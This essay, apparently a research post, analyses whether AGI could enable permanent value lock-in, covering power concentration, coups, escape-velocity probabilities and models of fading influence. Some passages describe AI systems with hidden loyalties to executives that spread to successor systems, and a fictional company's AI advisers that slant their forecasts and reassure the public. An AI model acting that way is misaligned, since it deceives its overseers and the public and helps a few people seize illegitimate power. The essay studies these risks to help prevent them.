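Japan and Germany could have built nuclear weapons decades ago but have chosen not to. Value lock-in might also be something that powerful people could do but never will. *AGI and Lock-in* is mostly about feasibility, so it offers little help with this question. For lock-in to happen, somebody has to want it, gain enough power to impose it on the world, and keep that power long enough to make it last. They also have to do it before competition or moral reflection settles the world's values in some other way.

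### Who would want it?

Rulers have often tried to eliminate rival values. In a Forethought essay, MacAskill cites the crusade that Pope Innocent III began in 1209 against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. The crusade killed about 200,000 Cathars, and by 1350 Catharism had disappeared from Europe. Mary I of England burned Protestants and made everyone attend Catholic Mass, and a few years later Elizabeth I outlawed the Mass and executed Catholics. Stalin's Great Terror killed around a million people in two years.

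These cases are good evidence that people with power will use it against competing views, but weaker evidence that anyone wants to fix values for a million years, since no ruler has ever had that option. A ruler who wants to stay in charge may not care what people believe in the distant future. Some leaders have also given up power willingly, as George Washington did after two terms as president.

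MacAskill replies that a ruler who has secured power for a while will usually have the same reasons to secure it for a bit longer. Whatever someone values, holding power helps to protect it. A democrat might think it reckless to leave open the possibility of a fascist takeover, and a fascist would feel the same about communism or democracy. Tomasik similarly argues in *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?* that any agent that judges actions by their consequences has a strong incentive to preserve its goals, because if they changed, it would start working towards different results. But someone whose goal is to find out what is right and do it would welcome some changes of mind.

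AGI could strengthen these motives. MacAskill expects it to cause an intelligence explosion, in which each generation of AI systems speeds up the development of the next. New weapons or unusually persuasive ideologies could then threaten whoever was in power. Mass surveillance that helped a government stop terrorists from making a bioweapon would also help it stop its opponents from organising. Leaders could therefore have widely supported reasons to build much of what they would need for lock-in.

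Longer lives would also give rulers a selfish reason to pursue lock-in. A ruler who expects to die at 80 gains little personally from making a regime last a thousand years, but one who doesn't age could enjoy its benefits the whole time.

Most governments today don't want to keep everything as it is, because voters expect them to improve people's lives. Karnofsky suggests that once technology is very advanced, there may be less left to improve, so some government might decide to preserve what it has. This seems a weaker motive for lock-in than the others, because people disagree about what would count as an improvement, and better technology wouldn't end that disagreement.

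### How could a few people gain enough power?

MacAskill thinks an intelligence explosion would probably leave one country or alliance far more powerful than all the others, because the same head start produces a larger gap in capability when progress is faster. If AI capabilities double every year, a developer six months ahead has systems about 1.4 times as capable as its closest rival's. If they double every month, its systems are 64 times as capable. But the rival might steal the leader's models, and the leader would still need time to turn better AI into factories or weapons.

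Power could also become concentrated within a country. In Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar consider AI that surpasses top human experts in areas such as weapons development, strategy and hacking. They identify three things that would make a coup easier: AI workers that institutions build to be loyal only to their leaders, hard-to-detect secret loyalties in AI systems, and sole access by a few people to the most useful capabilities. They think the most likely plotters are the heads of leading AI projects, heads of state and military officials, and they warn that even established democracies are at risk.

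Hadshar explains the mechanism further in 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak. With an AI workforce, a small group could do something equally ambitious without having to persuade anyone else that it was a good idea. If military AIs obeyed the head of state and not the law, the head of state could use them to stage a coup. A company could train its AI to be secretly loyal to its executives, and that AI could pass the loyalty on to the systems it helped to build, until AIs loyal to the executives were running the army. Even without AI, a few battalions have sometimes seized a country by persuading the rest of the army to stay out of it.

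But a coup in one country wouldn't give anyone control of the world. According to 80,000 Hours, no country today earns more than a quarter of world output and no company earns even 1%. A country or company could close the gap by outgrowing everyone else. Suppose a company with a monopoly on advanced AI starts with 1% of world output and grows by 50% a year, while the rest of the world grows by 3%. It would have half of all output after about 12 years and 99% after about 24. Governments would have to leave the company alone throughout, and nobody else could be allowed to build comparable AI, so this looks hard to do without political power as well.

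The people gaining power could also make it hard for others to notice. In a fictional scenario from 80,000 Hours, AI systems made by a company called Apex AI advise the council in charge of American AI development, and subtly favour Apex in their forecasts and recommendations. The AI advisers that ordinary people consult tell them not to worry. By 2035 Apex's executives could seize control openly, but they don't need to. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar describes a version in which elections continue and people get rich, while a handful of oligarchs make the political decisions that matter.

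Power might also stay spread out. Automating AI research might speed up progress only slightly, in which case competitors could keep pace. Most people who hold power today would lose out if someone else took over, so they have a strong reason to resist. Would-be dictators might not trust AI to carry out a coup, because it might turn on them. Some precautions are also already available. In the Cognitive Revolution podcast interview *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, Davidson recommends distributing control of military AI and requiring developers to be more open.

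For lock-in, it matters a lot whether the warnings come early enough, because a concentration of power is far easier to prevent than to reverse.

### Could humans lose control without a coup?

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control of society through incremental progress in AI, even if no machine were hostile. As AI replaced workers, the economy would depend less on people. AI would also produce more of the culture people consume. Governments that no longer needed their citizens' labour or taxes would have less reason to listen to them. Each company or government might be responding sensibly to competition, yet together they could make human influence almost impossible to recover.

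Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this account includes feedback that makes the problem worse but none that slows it down, such as opposition. People interpret new technology, form movements and fight over it, and societies have often changed course as a result. He uses "social singularity" to mean a sudden break in society that people cause because they expect advanced AI, possibly before it exists.

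Jedlička is probably right that people wouldn't accept all this quietly. But opposition depends on bargaining power, which people are losing in Kulveit and colleagues' account. Fear of AGI could also make concentration of power more likely. If every faction expects its rivals to try to seize power, each has a reason to try first, a danger 80,000 Hours also mentions.

Gradual disempowerment would mainly make a later value lock-in easier, by taking power from people who might have prevented it. It wouldn't be lock-in by itself. If AI-run companies and governments kept competing and changing, nobody's values would be fixed, even if humans never regained control.

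### Lock-in escape velocity

A group that gained power could extend its hold in stages, without knowing at the start how to keep it for a million years. MacAskill imagines a world government whose leaders can make themselves very likely to stay in power for 10 years. They use that time to make another 20 years very likely, then use the 20 to secure another 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". The leaders might begin by protecting only their own positions and lock in laws or values later. He thinks reaching escape velocity is probably already possible, since AGI may arrive within the next few years or decades.

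If each period is twice as long as the last, the total length of n periods is

10 × (2ⁿ − 1) years

The leaders would pass a million years in the 17th period, which would end after about 1.3 million.

How likely this is depends on what "very likely" means. If each step succeeds with probability 0.9, the chance that all 17 do is 0.9¹⁷, or about 17%. Lasting a billion years would take 27 steps, and the chance would fall to about 6%. Doubling the length of rule at each step helps a lot, because leaders who could extend their rule by only 10 years at a time, again with probability 0.9, would have a 0.5% chance of lasting 500 years. But even with doubling, the chance falls towards zero as the number of steps grows.

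The regime's chance of surviving levels off above zero only if the chances of failure at each step shrink fast enough that their sum over infinitely many steps is finite. If they are 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on, halving each time, they add up to 20%, and the chance of never failing is about 81%. If they are instead 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on (10% divided by the step number), they still shrink, but their sum grows without limit, so the regime is certain to fail eventually.

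It could still last a very long time, though. In that last case, the chance of completing 17 steps is about 70%. Lock-in requires only millions of years, so the leaders don't need the product of the steps' success probabilities to stay above zero forever. If each step succeeded with probability 0.994, they would have a 90% chance of completing all 17.

Even a constant 0.9 is demanding, because the periods get longer. It allows a risk of about 1% a year in the first decade, but only about 1 in 6 million a year by the 17th period, which lasts 655,360 years. The leaders therefore have to keep getting safer to keep the same odds. That is plausible if they are defeating rivals and replacing human officials with loyal AI, but less so after they have used up the obvious improvements.

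The 0.9 might also be an average over regimes that differ. Suppose half of them have a 99% chance of completing each step and half have an 81% chance. The average for the first step is still 90%, but the chance that a randomly chosen regime completes all 17 steps is about 44%, compared with 17% if every regime had a 90% chance at each step. The weaker regimes tend to fail early, so most of those left are strong. Our uncertainty about how secure such a regime would be therefore makes a very long-lasting one more likely than the simple calculation suggests.

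All these calculations depend on the leaders' motives staying the same, an assumption of the argument that Jacob Watts points out in a comment on one of MacAskill's posts. Leaders could stay in power for centuries and gradually change what they use that power for, without locking in their original values.

### Is some stable state bound to come eventually?

Karnofsky argues that lock-in could happen even if most powerful people would choose against it, because a society opposed to lock-in can always change its mind later. If it then favoured lock-in for even a few years, the result might be permanent. The longer the society lasts, the more chances it has to change its mind.

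If the chance of entering a permanently stable state is p each year, the chance of having entered one within T years is

1 − (1 − p)ᵀ

which approaches 1 as T grows, however small p is. With p at 1 in 100,000, the chance over a million years is about 99.995%.

But this argument doesn't establish when lock-in will happen, because that depends on the size of p, and the argument works for any size. With the same p, the chance of entering a stable state in the next century is only 0.1%. If p were 1 in 100, it would be 63%. Lock-in is practically certain within a million years in both cases, but it is likely this century only in the second.

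Karnofsky notes that digital people might think much faster than humans, so a lot could happen to their societies before 2100. If they ran a thousand times faster, 10 calendar years would contain 10,000 years of their history. If each of those 10,000 years carried a 1 in 100,000 chance of lock-in, the chance of lock-in during the decade would be about 10%. This gives some reason to expect lock-in soon after digital people exist, as long as political change speeds up along with thought.

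The argument also assumes that p, the annual chance of lock-in, doesn't keep falling. If p starts at 1 in 1,000 and halves every century, the chance that lock-in ever happens is only about 18%. An open society might keep lowering p by getting steadily better at stopping anyone from seizing power.

A small yearly chance of entering a stable state does not make lock-in inevitable if that state can end. Suppose a world without lock-in has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of falling under a regime with fixed values, and each such regime has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of collapsing. In the long run, the world would be under one of these regimes about 9% of the time. Each would last a thousand years on average, which is far too short to count as lock-in.

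And a permanently stable state needn't involve anyone's chosen values. Extinction is permanent, and competition might also produce a world that stops changing.

### What if competition decides?

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson complains that MacAskill conflates takeover with competition. Hanson thinks the dramatic predictions in MacAskill's book depend on a takeover, and that immortality doesn't make one likely. Immortal beings could go on competing, and biologists until recently thought that individual bacteria, which compete fiercely, were immortal. Nor does immortality keep values stable. Cities, clubs and companies can last indefinitely, but their values often change. Software doesn't age, but programmers keep changing it, and it still tends to stop working properly. Hanson thinks the only scenario MacAskill describes that might produce lock-in is Bostrom's sudden takeover by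 a single AI, which he considers unlikely.

*AGI and Lock-in*, which appeared after Hanson's review, answers part of his objection by describing how an institution might keep its goals unchanged. It doesn't answer his doubts about a takeover, because it assumes that one institution is already dominant. MacAskill's later essay and the work on coups describe several routes to dominance that don't require an AI to take over within weeks. These routes make Hanson's doubts less decisive, but they don't show that the world will end up with a single ruler.

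Karnofsky thinks technology is less likely to remove military competition than anything else that has kept societies changing. That competition might end if the first developer of advanced AI gained a lead equivalent to several centuries of progress, or if the major powers divided up the galaxy by treaty. Even if competition continued, the result might be predictable. The hardest-working and most aggressive digital beings could come to populate most of the galaxy, doing little except gathering resources.

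He therefore distinguishes three long-run futures. Governments might lock in whatever they choose, competition might lead to a predictable result, or the world might stay free and unpredictable, perhaps because people deliberately kept it that way. If all three are possible and this century determines which one we get, he thinks there is a pretty good case for calling this the most important century.

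That seems right if people's choices could lead to any of the three. But if Hanson is right about how strong competition is, it might prevail whatever anyone does this century. A free and unpredictable world would also need protection from the other two outcomes for millions of years, which might be as hard to build as a lock-in.

Karnofsky calls lock-in a weak point of his "most important century" series. He describes his main discussion of it as "pretty hand-wavy" and says he is far from confident in his reasoning. He considers this weakness less important than the question of whether advanced AI would change the world very quickly, or even very much. He thinks that even without lock-in, his argument about a last chance to shape the transition would stand, and most people would still be giving it far too little attention.

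### Would moral reflection lead everyone to the same values?

If careful reflection led everyone to the same values, those values could become stable without anyone imposing them. For this to happen instead of lock-in, the people in power would have to reflect before locking in any values, and then act on their conclusions. A dictator might conclude that he ought to share power but not want to. So even if there are moral truths that everyone could discover, convergence isn't guaranteed.

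Concentrated power would probably make moral reflection less likely. 80,000 Hours argues that when many people share power, some of them will probably choose to reflect, and their disagreements will prompt others to do the same. A small group might never question its views, and could make its moral blind spots permanent, as the Romans or the Victorians might have done given the chance. In the same article, 80,000 Hours allows that a small group might care a lot about finding out what is right. Such a group would reflect more than a divided world, but with fewer perspectives.

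MacAskill argues in *Bootstrapping to viatopia* (2025) that reflection could build on itself in the same way as entrenchment. ("Viatopia" is his word for a society on track to reach something close to the best possible outcome.) The country leading in AI might pause development for a month, decide it needed another month, and then take several more. Or it might invite every country to spend a month writing a constitution for the world after AGI, and they might adopt a temporary one for a year while they keep writing.

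Starting with a one-month pause is useful because it is much easier to agree to than a pause of several decades. But there is less reason to expect the steps to grow. Holding power gives a ruler more means of keeping it, whereas a month of reflection doesn't obviously make people want a longer one, and they might decide they already have the answer. Watts adds that a series of constitutions, each lasting longer than the one before, could be a gradual slide into lock-in.

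Hanson doubts that expert deliberation has changed values much so far, so he doesn't expect it to in future. If he is right about the past, that is some evidence against convergence, but not strong evidence, because nobody has had centuries to deliberate with the help of AI.

Tomasik raises another possibility, that a future civilisation will eventually preserve its goals, but only after they have drifted far from the values of people alive today. Lock-in would then happen, but the people who hold power when AGI arrives might have little say over which values are locked in.

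### Could people simply refuse?

Most people would probably refuse to commit themselves, their descendants and everyone else to one set of values forever. They know they have changed their minds before, and many are glad their ancestors couldn't make ancestral views permanent. 80,000 Hours thinks most people would strongly oppose handing the future to a handful of people. If those who refuse keep most of the power, lock-in is unlikely to happen soon.

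To prevent lock-in, those who refuse it would have to keep refusing and stop everyone else from choosing it. Suppose ten powers share the world and each has a 90% chance of refusing. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all ten refuse is about 35%, so at least one would probably choose lock-in. But to lock in the values of the whole world, that power would also have to defeat the other nine or persuade them to adopt its values. So the likelihood that somebody would choose lock-in is much stronger evidence that it would happen in a world with one ruler than in a world with ten.

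People who would never make a permanent commitment might agree to a temporary one. In an emergency, voters might accept ten years of AI surveillance and expect to decide again afterwards. When the ten years ended, the government might control the information voters relied on or no longer need their consent, so the regime could last a million years without anyone having been asked to approve that. Escape velocity, in which a temporary regime gains the means to extend itself, is therefore a more serious threat to reluctant populations than a single irrevocable decision.

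To prevent this, people might have to make some protections, such as free speech or limits on any one country's power, extremely hard to remove. In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill calls this the lock-in paradox, because a society may have to lock in some institutions to avoid a more complete lock-in of values. Hanson thinks MacAskill badly underestimates the danger of this approach, because a central authority strong enough to limit competition between nations and keep options open for centuries of reflection would also be strong enough to impose its own values. He expects values to converge much faster under such an authority than under competition.

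MacAskill's approach seems safer if the protections divide power and don't require a new authority to enforce them. It is unclear whether this is possible, because stopping any country from becoming dominant means enforcing rules against the strongest one, which would take either a still stronger power or a coalition that never breaks up.

### How likely is it?

The published probabilities are mostly about when AGI will arrive. MacAskill's August 2025 essay cites Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts from people who choose to take part. At the time, it gave a 77% chance of AGI by 2045 and 90% by 2100, on one definition of AGI. 80,000 Hours cites a survey in which leading AI researchers gave a 50% chance that AI could do every human task by 2047. In the same survey, the date for a 50% chance of automating every human occupation was 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the 69-year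 gap suggests that the answers depend heavily on how the question is worded.

The same sources give few numerical estimates of what would happen after AGI. MacAskill thinks it "fairly likely" that some people will try to control the long-run future once they can. His one numerical estimate is that this century will remove about a third of the expected variation in how good the future could be, but that estimate also covers extinction and AI takeover. 80,000 Hours calls extreme concentration of power likely enough to be very concerning, but far from guaranteed. Tomasik says he is unsure how likely a superintelligent civilisation is to preserve its goals.

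The lack of numbers matters because the chance of lock-in depends mostly on the steps after AGI. Suppose there is a 90% chance of AGI this century. For lock-in to follow this century, some group would then have to gain control of the world, want to fix its values, and succeed. If each of these steps has a 50% chance, given the steps before it, the chance of lock-in by this route is about 11%. If each has an 80% chance, it is about 46%. Raising the chance of AGI from 90% to 100% would add only about one percentage point to the first figure and five to the second.

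## How strongly would a coming lock-in concentrate influence in the decades before it?

Even if lock-in were certain, people living just before it might have no more influence over it than people who lived centuries earlier. MacAskill describes the Value Lock-In view as a graph on which influence stays low throughout history except for one spike at about the present. He calls this an approximation, because earlier people could also matter a great deal if they prevented an extinction or shaped the values of those alive at lock-in. The width of the spike depends mostly on how long such earlier influence lasts.

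### A model of fading and freezing

The following model is an invented illustration, not one from the literature. Somebody shifts society's values by one unit. The shift fades at a constant rate of d a year, as people forget, die or come under other influences, so the share left after T years is

e^(−dT)

If lock-in happens at that point, whatever is left freezes and lasts for another L years. The total effect, counted in units of shift multiplied by years, is

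(1 − e^(−dT))/d + L × e^(−dT)

The first term is the effect before lock-in, and the second is the effect after it. Without lock-in, the shift fades completely and the total is only 1/d.

Suppose that half of any shift fades every 50 years, which makes d about 1.4% a year. When values freeze, an act 25 years before lock-in has 71% of its effect left, compared with 50% for an act 50 years before, 25% at 100 years and 6% at 200. Without lock-in, each act would have a total effect of about 72. If the locked state lasts a million years, the act 50 years before it has a total effect of about 500,000, or roughly 7,000 times as much. Lock-in multiplies the total effect of an act 500 years before it by only about 15, and adds about 1% to the effect of an act 1,000 years before it.

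The figure of 7,000 assumes that the locked state lasts a million years, but the concentration of influence depends only on the half-life. If the locked state lasted a billion years, acts 50 and 200 years before it would both gain a thousand times as much, and the later act would still matter eight times as much as the earlier one. If people had pushed equally hard in every year of a very long past, half of the influence that survived to lock-in would come from the last 50 years, and three quarters from the last 100.

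In the model, lock-in freezes whatever values prevail in society. If one ruler or company takes over, lock-in freezes that ruler's or company's values instead. A change in public opinion then matters only if it affects who takes over or what they want. A small shift in the views of a few people at a leading AI company might matter more than a large shift among voters. Influence would still fade with time, but we would have to measure it in a much smaller group, where turnover might be faster.

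### How this compares with published models

Philosophers have written more about whether influence on the far future fades than about what happens if it stops fading. Tarsney (2023), in *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*, compares two ways of spending $1 million. One funds public health programmes that give people about 10,000 extra years of healthy life. The other slightly raises the chance that the world will be in some better state 1,000 years from now. His main example of such a state is the survival of civilisation, but he says the model could also apply to improved institutions or values.

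After those 1,000 years, events that cancel the difference occur at a constant rate r. Some destroy the better state, and others would have brought it about anyway. The chance that none has happened after t years is e^(−rt), the same expression as for fading values. If humanity settles other stars, the second way of spending the money does more good as long as r is below about 1.35 in 10,000 a year. If humanity never leaves the solar system, r has to be below about 1.2 in 100 million a year. Tarsney chose pessimistic figures for most other quantities. With more generous ones, the threshold for a civilisation that stays in the solar system rises to about 0.6% a year.

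A 50-year half-life corresponds to 1.4% a year, which is too high in all three cases. So if changes in values fade that quickly and nothing stops the fading, public health is the better use of the money. Lock-in would reduce r almost to zero at a particular date, but Tarsney keeps r constant, although he later allows for uncertainty about it. He applies r only after the first 1,000 years, which his model represents with a single number, the change in the probability of the better state. A lock-in this century would fall within those 1,000 years.

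*The Washout Argument Against Longtermism* is more pessimistic. It argues that nothing we can do now gives us good reason to expect a non-negligible positive influence on events more than a billion years away. Someone could accept this and still think the last decades before lock-in are special, because a million years is enough to make an act 50 years before lock-in thousands of times more important. But if we can't expect to have a positive influence over a billion years because we can't tell which actions help, the same might be true over a million years.

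Influence fades only if something pulls values back towards where they would have been anyway. An unpredictable future isn't enough. Tarsney gives the example of a society whose moral values move up or down one step at random in each period. Someone who moves them up one step improves their expected position by one step at every later date. In the model, d is then zero, and an act 5,000 years before lock-in has as much expected effect as one the day before.

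An act's influence does depend on how long before lock-in it happens if values drift randomly and the outcome depends only on which of two sides they end up on, such as democracy or autocracy. The effect of a single shift in values on the odds is then inversely proportional to the square root of the time remaining, so an act 5,000 years before lock-in has a tenth of the influence of one 50 years before. If influence instead halved every 50 years, the earlier act would have practically none.

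### If values barely fade

Nobody has measured the half-life of a change in values, and it surely differs between values. The share of the change left at lock-in depends on the half-life as follows.

| Time of the act before lock-in | 50-year half-life | 500-year half-life | 5,000-year half-life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 years | 71% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 50 years | 50% | 93% | 99% |
| 100 years | 25% | 87% | 99% |
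| 200 years | 6% | 76% | 97% |
| 2,000 years | practically none | 6% | 76% |

If influence has a half-life of 5,000 years, someone who founded a religion 2,000 years before lock-in still has most of their influence when it happens. Founders also tend to cause a much larger initial shift, so they could easily rival the last generation before lock-in.

MacAskill's example of the American founders needs less persistence than that. In his Forethought essay, he points out that the liberal values in the Constitution have survived in recognisable form for more than 250 years and gained power. Suppose lock-in comes in 2050, 263 years after the founders drafted the Constitution. With a 500-year half-life, 69% of their influence would be left. With a 50-year half-life, less than 3% would be left, but that would still equal the remaining influence of someone who acts 25 years before lock-in if the founders'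 original shift was 27 times as large. Few people alive today can expect to have even a twenty-seventh of the founders' original effect.

People alive shortly before lock-in would have a lot of control over whether the founders' values reached the far future. This wouldn't reduce the founders' influence, because generations don't share a fixed amount of it. The founders could have made a liberal outcome much more likely even if the last generation before lock-in could still prevent it.

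Mogensen finds it surprising that later people could be more influential at all, since earlier people shape later ones and not the other way round. One answer is that influence fades over time. If it didn't, people in 1787 could have influenced a lock-in in 2050 by shaping everyone who came after them. The last generation before the lock-in has an advantage only to the extent that earlier generations' influence on it has faded.

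The founders also knew nothing about AGI, which might seem to make them pivotal but not influential, like MacAskill's hunter-gatherer. Mogensen points out that MacAskill treats past people's ignorance as limiting their influence, yet says that the probabilities in his definition are our own. One possible fix is to ask what past people would have chosen, given their own beliefs, if they had tried to do the most good, and then to judge that choice by our probabilities. The founders' ignorance of AGI matters much less on this test, because they might well have chosen to write a lasting constitution, which a later lock-in could preserve.

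Mogensen also doubts that MacAskill clearly distinguishes spending resources directly from investing them. MacAskill counts time spent recruiting more impartial altruists as investment. But he also says that people in 1600 had few chances to shape the long-run future, except perhaps by shaping lasting values, such as through religious institutions. This suggests that he counts changing people's values as direct spending. The distinction matters a lot here because someone living 50 years before lock-in would have nearly all their influence through other people. If all of that counted as investment, only the people making the decisions at lock-in would be influential by MacAskill's definition, and the spike in influence would last only a few years.

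### If nobody can tell when lock-in will come

The calculations so far assume a known date. Suppose instead that lock-in has the same chance h of happening every year, given that it hasn't happened yet. Someone who acts now might have to wait one year or a thousand. Averaged over all the possible dates, the share of their influence that survives until lock-in is

h/(h + d)

The formula doesn't include the date of the act. If h is 1 in 1,000 and the half-life is 50 years, the expected share is about 7% for someone who acts in the year 1000, and still about 7% for someone who acts in 2000 if lock-in hasn't happened by then. Historians living after lock-in could see that the last few decades before it had mattered most, but people living in those decades could not have known this and would have had no better opportunities than anyone else.

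Even when the risk is constant, earlier people have an advantage because they are more likely to be alive before lock-in. MacAskill doesn't count this advantage as part of influentialness. He follows Trammell's model of when philanthropists should spend, which includes the yearly risk of extinction or lock-in in the discount rate. If h is 1 in 1,000, the chance that lock-in hasn't happened falls by only about 10% a century, so the advantage declines gradually rather than spiking.

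Influence is concentrated in a few decades only if the risk of lock-in rises sharply at a foreseeable time. According to the argument from AGI, the arrival of AGI would cause such a rise. Suppose the risk is 1 in 100,000 a year before AGI and 2% a year afterwards, again with a 50-year half-life.

| When someone acts | Expected share left at lock-in |
|---|---|
| 1,000 years before AGI | 0.07% |
| 200 years before | 4% |
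| 100 years before | 15% |
| 50 years before | 30% |
| 25 years before | 42% |
| When AGI arrives | 59% |

Someone who acts when AGI arrives has about 800 times as much influence as someone who acts 1,000 years earlier. Influence then stays at 59% until lock-in, which on these figures comes 50 years later on average. Influence is therefore still rising towards that level in the decades before AGI, and those decades are close to the peak only if lock-in follows AGI quickly.

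It also matters how well people can predict when AGI will arrive. Someone who acts today can expect about 32% of their influence to survive until lock-in if AGI is equally likely to arrive in any of the next 100 years, but only about 4% if it is equally likely to arrive in any of the next 1,000. A sharp rise in risk therefore gives people today little extra influence if its date is completely unknown.

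MacAskill thinks the risk of lock-in will rise suddenly and soon. In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, he puts the chance that an intelligence explosion starts within ten years at more than 1 in 3. If technology and industry then grew explosively, many of the technologies that could make values last would arrive in quick succession. His estimate is only for the start of the explosion, though, and the risk of lock-in might rise much later or only slightly.

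The same explosion would probably bring great turmoil at first, which could make influence fade faster. If the half-life fell from 50 years to 2 for the last ten years before lock-in, an act 40 years before lock-in would have only about 2% of its effect left, compared with 57% if the half-life had stayed at 50. Influence would be even more concentrated, but in the last few years before lock-in, when AI systems might be making most of the decisions. People who act today would have less influence than in the simple model, unless they changed something that could survive the turmoil.

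### When is it too late?

The outcome may be decided years before anyone's values are fixed. In *The date of AI Takeover*, Kokotajlo (2020) argues that people planning their careers around a possible AI takeover should care about the point of no return, when they lose most of their ability to reduce the risk. In one example, a superhuman AI is still confined, but nobody knows how to align it. Other developers are about to build their own, and there isn't enough time to convince them of the danger. It is already too late to stop the AIs, even though they might take years to conquer the world.

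AI doesn't have to be very capable for this to happen. In another of Kokotajlo's examples, fairly weak AI systems spread through the economy and make so much money that political opposition prevents anyone from slowing their development. In a third, AI is good only at persuasion, but public debate has become so partisan that nobody can get governments or AI projects to take the risk seriously.

A lock-in by people could have a similar point of no return. MacAskill thinks it might come well before the technology for fixing values exists, because leaders could already have reached lock-in escape velocity. Under the definition in *AGI and Lock-in*, lock-in would already have happened by then, because an ideal observer could see that few outcomes still had a real chance. But most people would probably date it from a visible event, such as the day a constitution-enforcing AGI took charge.

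The model should therefore count back from the point of no return. If the outcome is decided 20 years before values visibly freeze, someone who acts 10 years before the freeze achieves nothing lasting. Counting back from the freeze would wrongly assign that person 87% of their original influence.

Kokotajlo adds that people may lose influence gradually, and that this may already have begun. Suppose 2% of the outcome becomes fixed each year for 50 years, and influence over the rest still has a 50-year half-life. On average, someone who acts at the start keeps 72% of their influence. Someone who acts halfway through keeps 42%, because half of the outcome is already fixed, and someone who acts at the end has none. In that case, the best time to act is at the start, when there may be little sign that anything is being decided.

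According to Jedlička, early choices about the technology and governance of AI can have lasting effects on how later models behave and how people use them. His examples include alignment procedures and the rules for whose instructions a model should follow first, which turn a company's or country's policy into a machine's behaviour. He notes that in the history of technology, such choices have often become hard to reverse because people had coordinated around them or already spent money on them, rather than because they were the best available. The effects of a decision that seems minor might therefore last much longer than those of a successful political campaign.

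A coming lock-in might also give some warning. In the simulation by Qiu and colleagues, where people and an AI learned from each other, the diversity of opinions fell visibly before the group became locked in. But a takeover by a small group might give no such sign, since everyone else could go on disagreeing until the takeover was complete.

### Would the same thing have happened anyway?

Contingency fits easily into the model. Suppose somebody introduces a reform that others would have brought about anyway at a rate of a per year. The share of the reformer's influence that both survives and still makes a difference at lock-in is

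e^(−(d + a)T)

Low contingency therefore concentrates influence further, just as faster fading does. For example, if a reform fades by only 0.2% a year but others would introduce it at a rate of 2% a year, someone who introduces it 200 years before lock-in keeps about 1% of their influence, compared with 58% for someone who introduces it 25 years before. With fading alone, the earlier reformer would keep 67%. So even when changes are very durable, the last generation before lock-in can have most of the influence if those changes were likely to happen eventually.

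This could considerably weaken the example of the American founders. If another country would have written a similar constitution within a few decades and become just as powerful, the founders mostly changed when and where liberal institutions appeared. The outcome of a race to AGI between two evenly matched rivals is more contingent. MacAskill thinks whether the United States or China becomes dominant could affect the value of the future for a very long time, even if the winner's system of government later changes dramatically.

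Extinction isn't fully contingent either. MacAskill thinks that if humans died out but most other mammals survived, another species would probably build a civilisation while the Earth was still habitable. Even if none did, he sees a roughly 50% chance that aliens would eventually settle our part of the universe. Someone who thinks those civilisations would be just as good as ours should therefore value preventing extinction perhaps 75% less than if the universe would otherwise stay empty.

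### Do people know which way to push?

Someone who pushes the wrong way before a lock-in makes the future worse for a very long time. Suppose a person has a probability q of pushing the right way, and a mistake does as much harm as a success does good. Their expected effect is then 2q − 1 times what it would be if they were certain to push the right way. A person who is right 60% of the time has 20% of the full expected effect, and one who is right 51% of the time has 2%. A person who is right less than half the time would do better to do nothing.

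MacAskill notes that well-educated Europeans in 1600 thought women and people of other races and religions had lower moral standing. If they had been able to shape a lock-in, they might have made those views permanent. People's knowledge has improved since then, which gives the last generation before a lock-in another advantage over earlier ones. But MacAskill also points out that rapid change makes it harder to plan for the long term, because plans depend on technologies that nobody can predict. In the decades before AGI, people might understand ethics better than ever but be less able to predict the effects of their actions.

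Tarsney thinks that ignorance is a much bigger obstacle than lack of power. He imagines an ordinary person who knows the exact chances of every consequence of every possible action. Without any unusual power, that person could write a book with precise instructions for putting civilisation on a good path, and with enough new theorems, scientific discoveries and correct predictions to persuade the people in charge to follow it. Tarsney suggests that some features of our institutions or values may become very hard to change after a certain time, and that we could influence them before then if we knew which they were. But we may understand societies too poorly to identify them.

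These discounts can greatly reduce the 7,000-fold effect of an act 50 years before lock-in. Suppose lock-in has a 10% chance of happening, the person is right 60% of the time, and there is a 50% chance that somebody else would have done the same thing. The factor falls from 7,000 to 70, if we don't discount the act's ordinary effect. A longer lock-in would raise it again, but someone with no idea which way to push would still have an expected effect of zero.

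### Why most people in a pivotal period may have little influence

The model measures the effect of a shift of a given size, but the size of the shift that one person can cause depends partly on how many other people are also influencing values. With a 50-year half-life, four times as much of a shift survives until lock-in if it happens a century later. The world's population also roughly quadrupled during the 20th century. If everybody alive had an equal say over their society's values, the average person in 2000 would therefore have had about as much influence on a later lock-in as the average person in 1900, while the world's population as a whole would have had four times as much in 2000 as in 1900.

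MacAskill's comparison of the 17th and 20th centuries in *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* works similarly, since a person in the less populous 17th century had five times as large a share of the total. If lock-in comes in 2050 and the half-life is 50 years, an average person in 1950 has about 13 times as much influence on it as an average person in 1650. If the half-life is longer than about 130 years, the person in 1650 has more.

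Most people never try to shape the long-run future, so the number who do may matter more than the size of the population. That number could rise very quickly once lock-in was obviously close. Suppose 1,000 people are trying 40 years before lock-in and a million are trying in the final year, and that each group starts with the same total influence, split equally among its members. By the time of lock-in, 43% of the earlier group's influence has faded, but each of its members still has about 570 times as much as each member of the later group. An individual's best opportunity could therefore come decades before the period when people as a whole have the most influence.

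Tarsney's figures show how small the effect of one contribution can be. He estimates that $1 million buys about 20,000 hours of work, or two trillionths of all the work humanity will do in the next 1,000 years. He assumes that devoting all of that work to survival would raise humanity's chance of surviving the 1,000 years by one percentage point, so $1 million would raise it by only 2 in 100 trillion. If the benefits last for a million years on average and humanity stays in the solar system, this is worth about 120 years of healthy life, far less than the 10,000 from spending the same money on public health. Tarsney intends his estimate of this effect as a very cautious lower limit, because early contributions to a neglected problem should achieve more than the average. Another estimate he cites implies an effect five million times larger, and he warns against taking any of these numbers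 too seriously.

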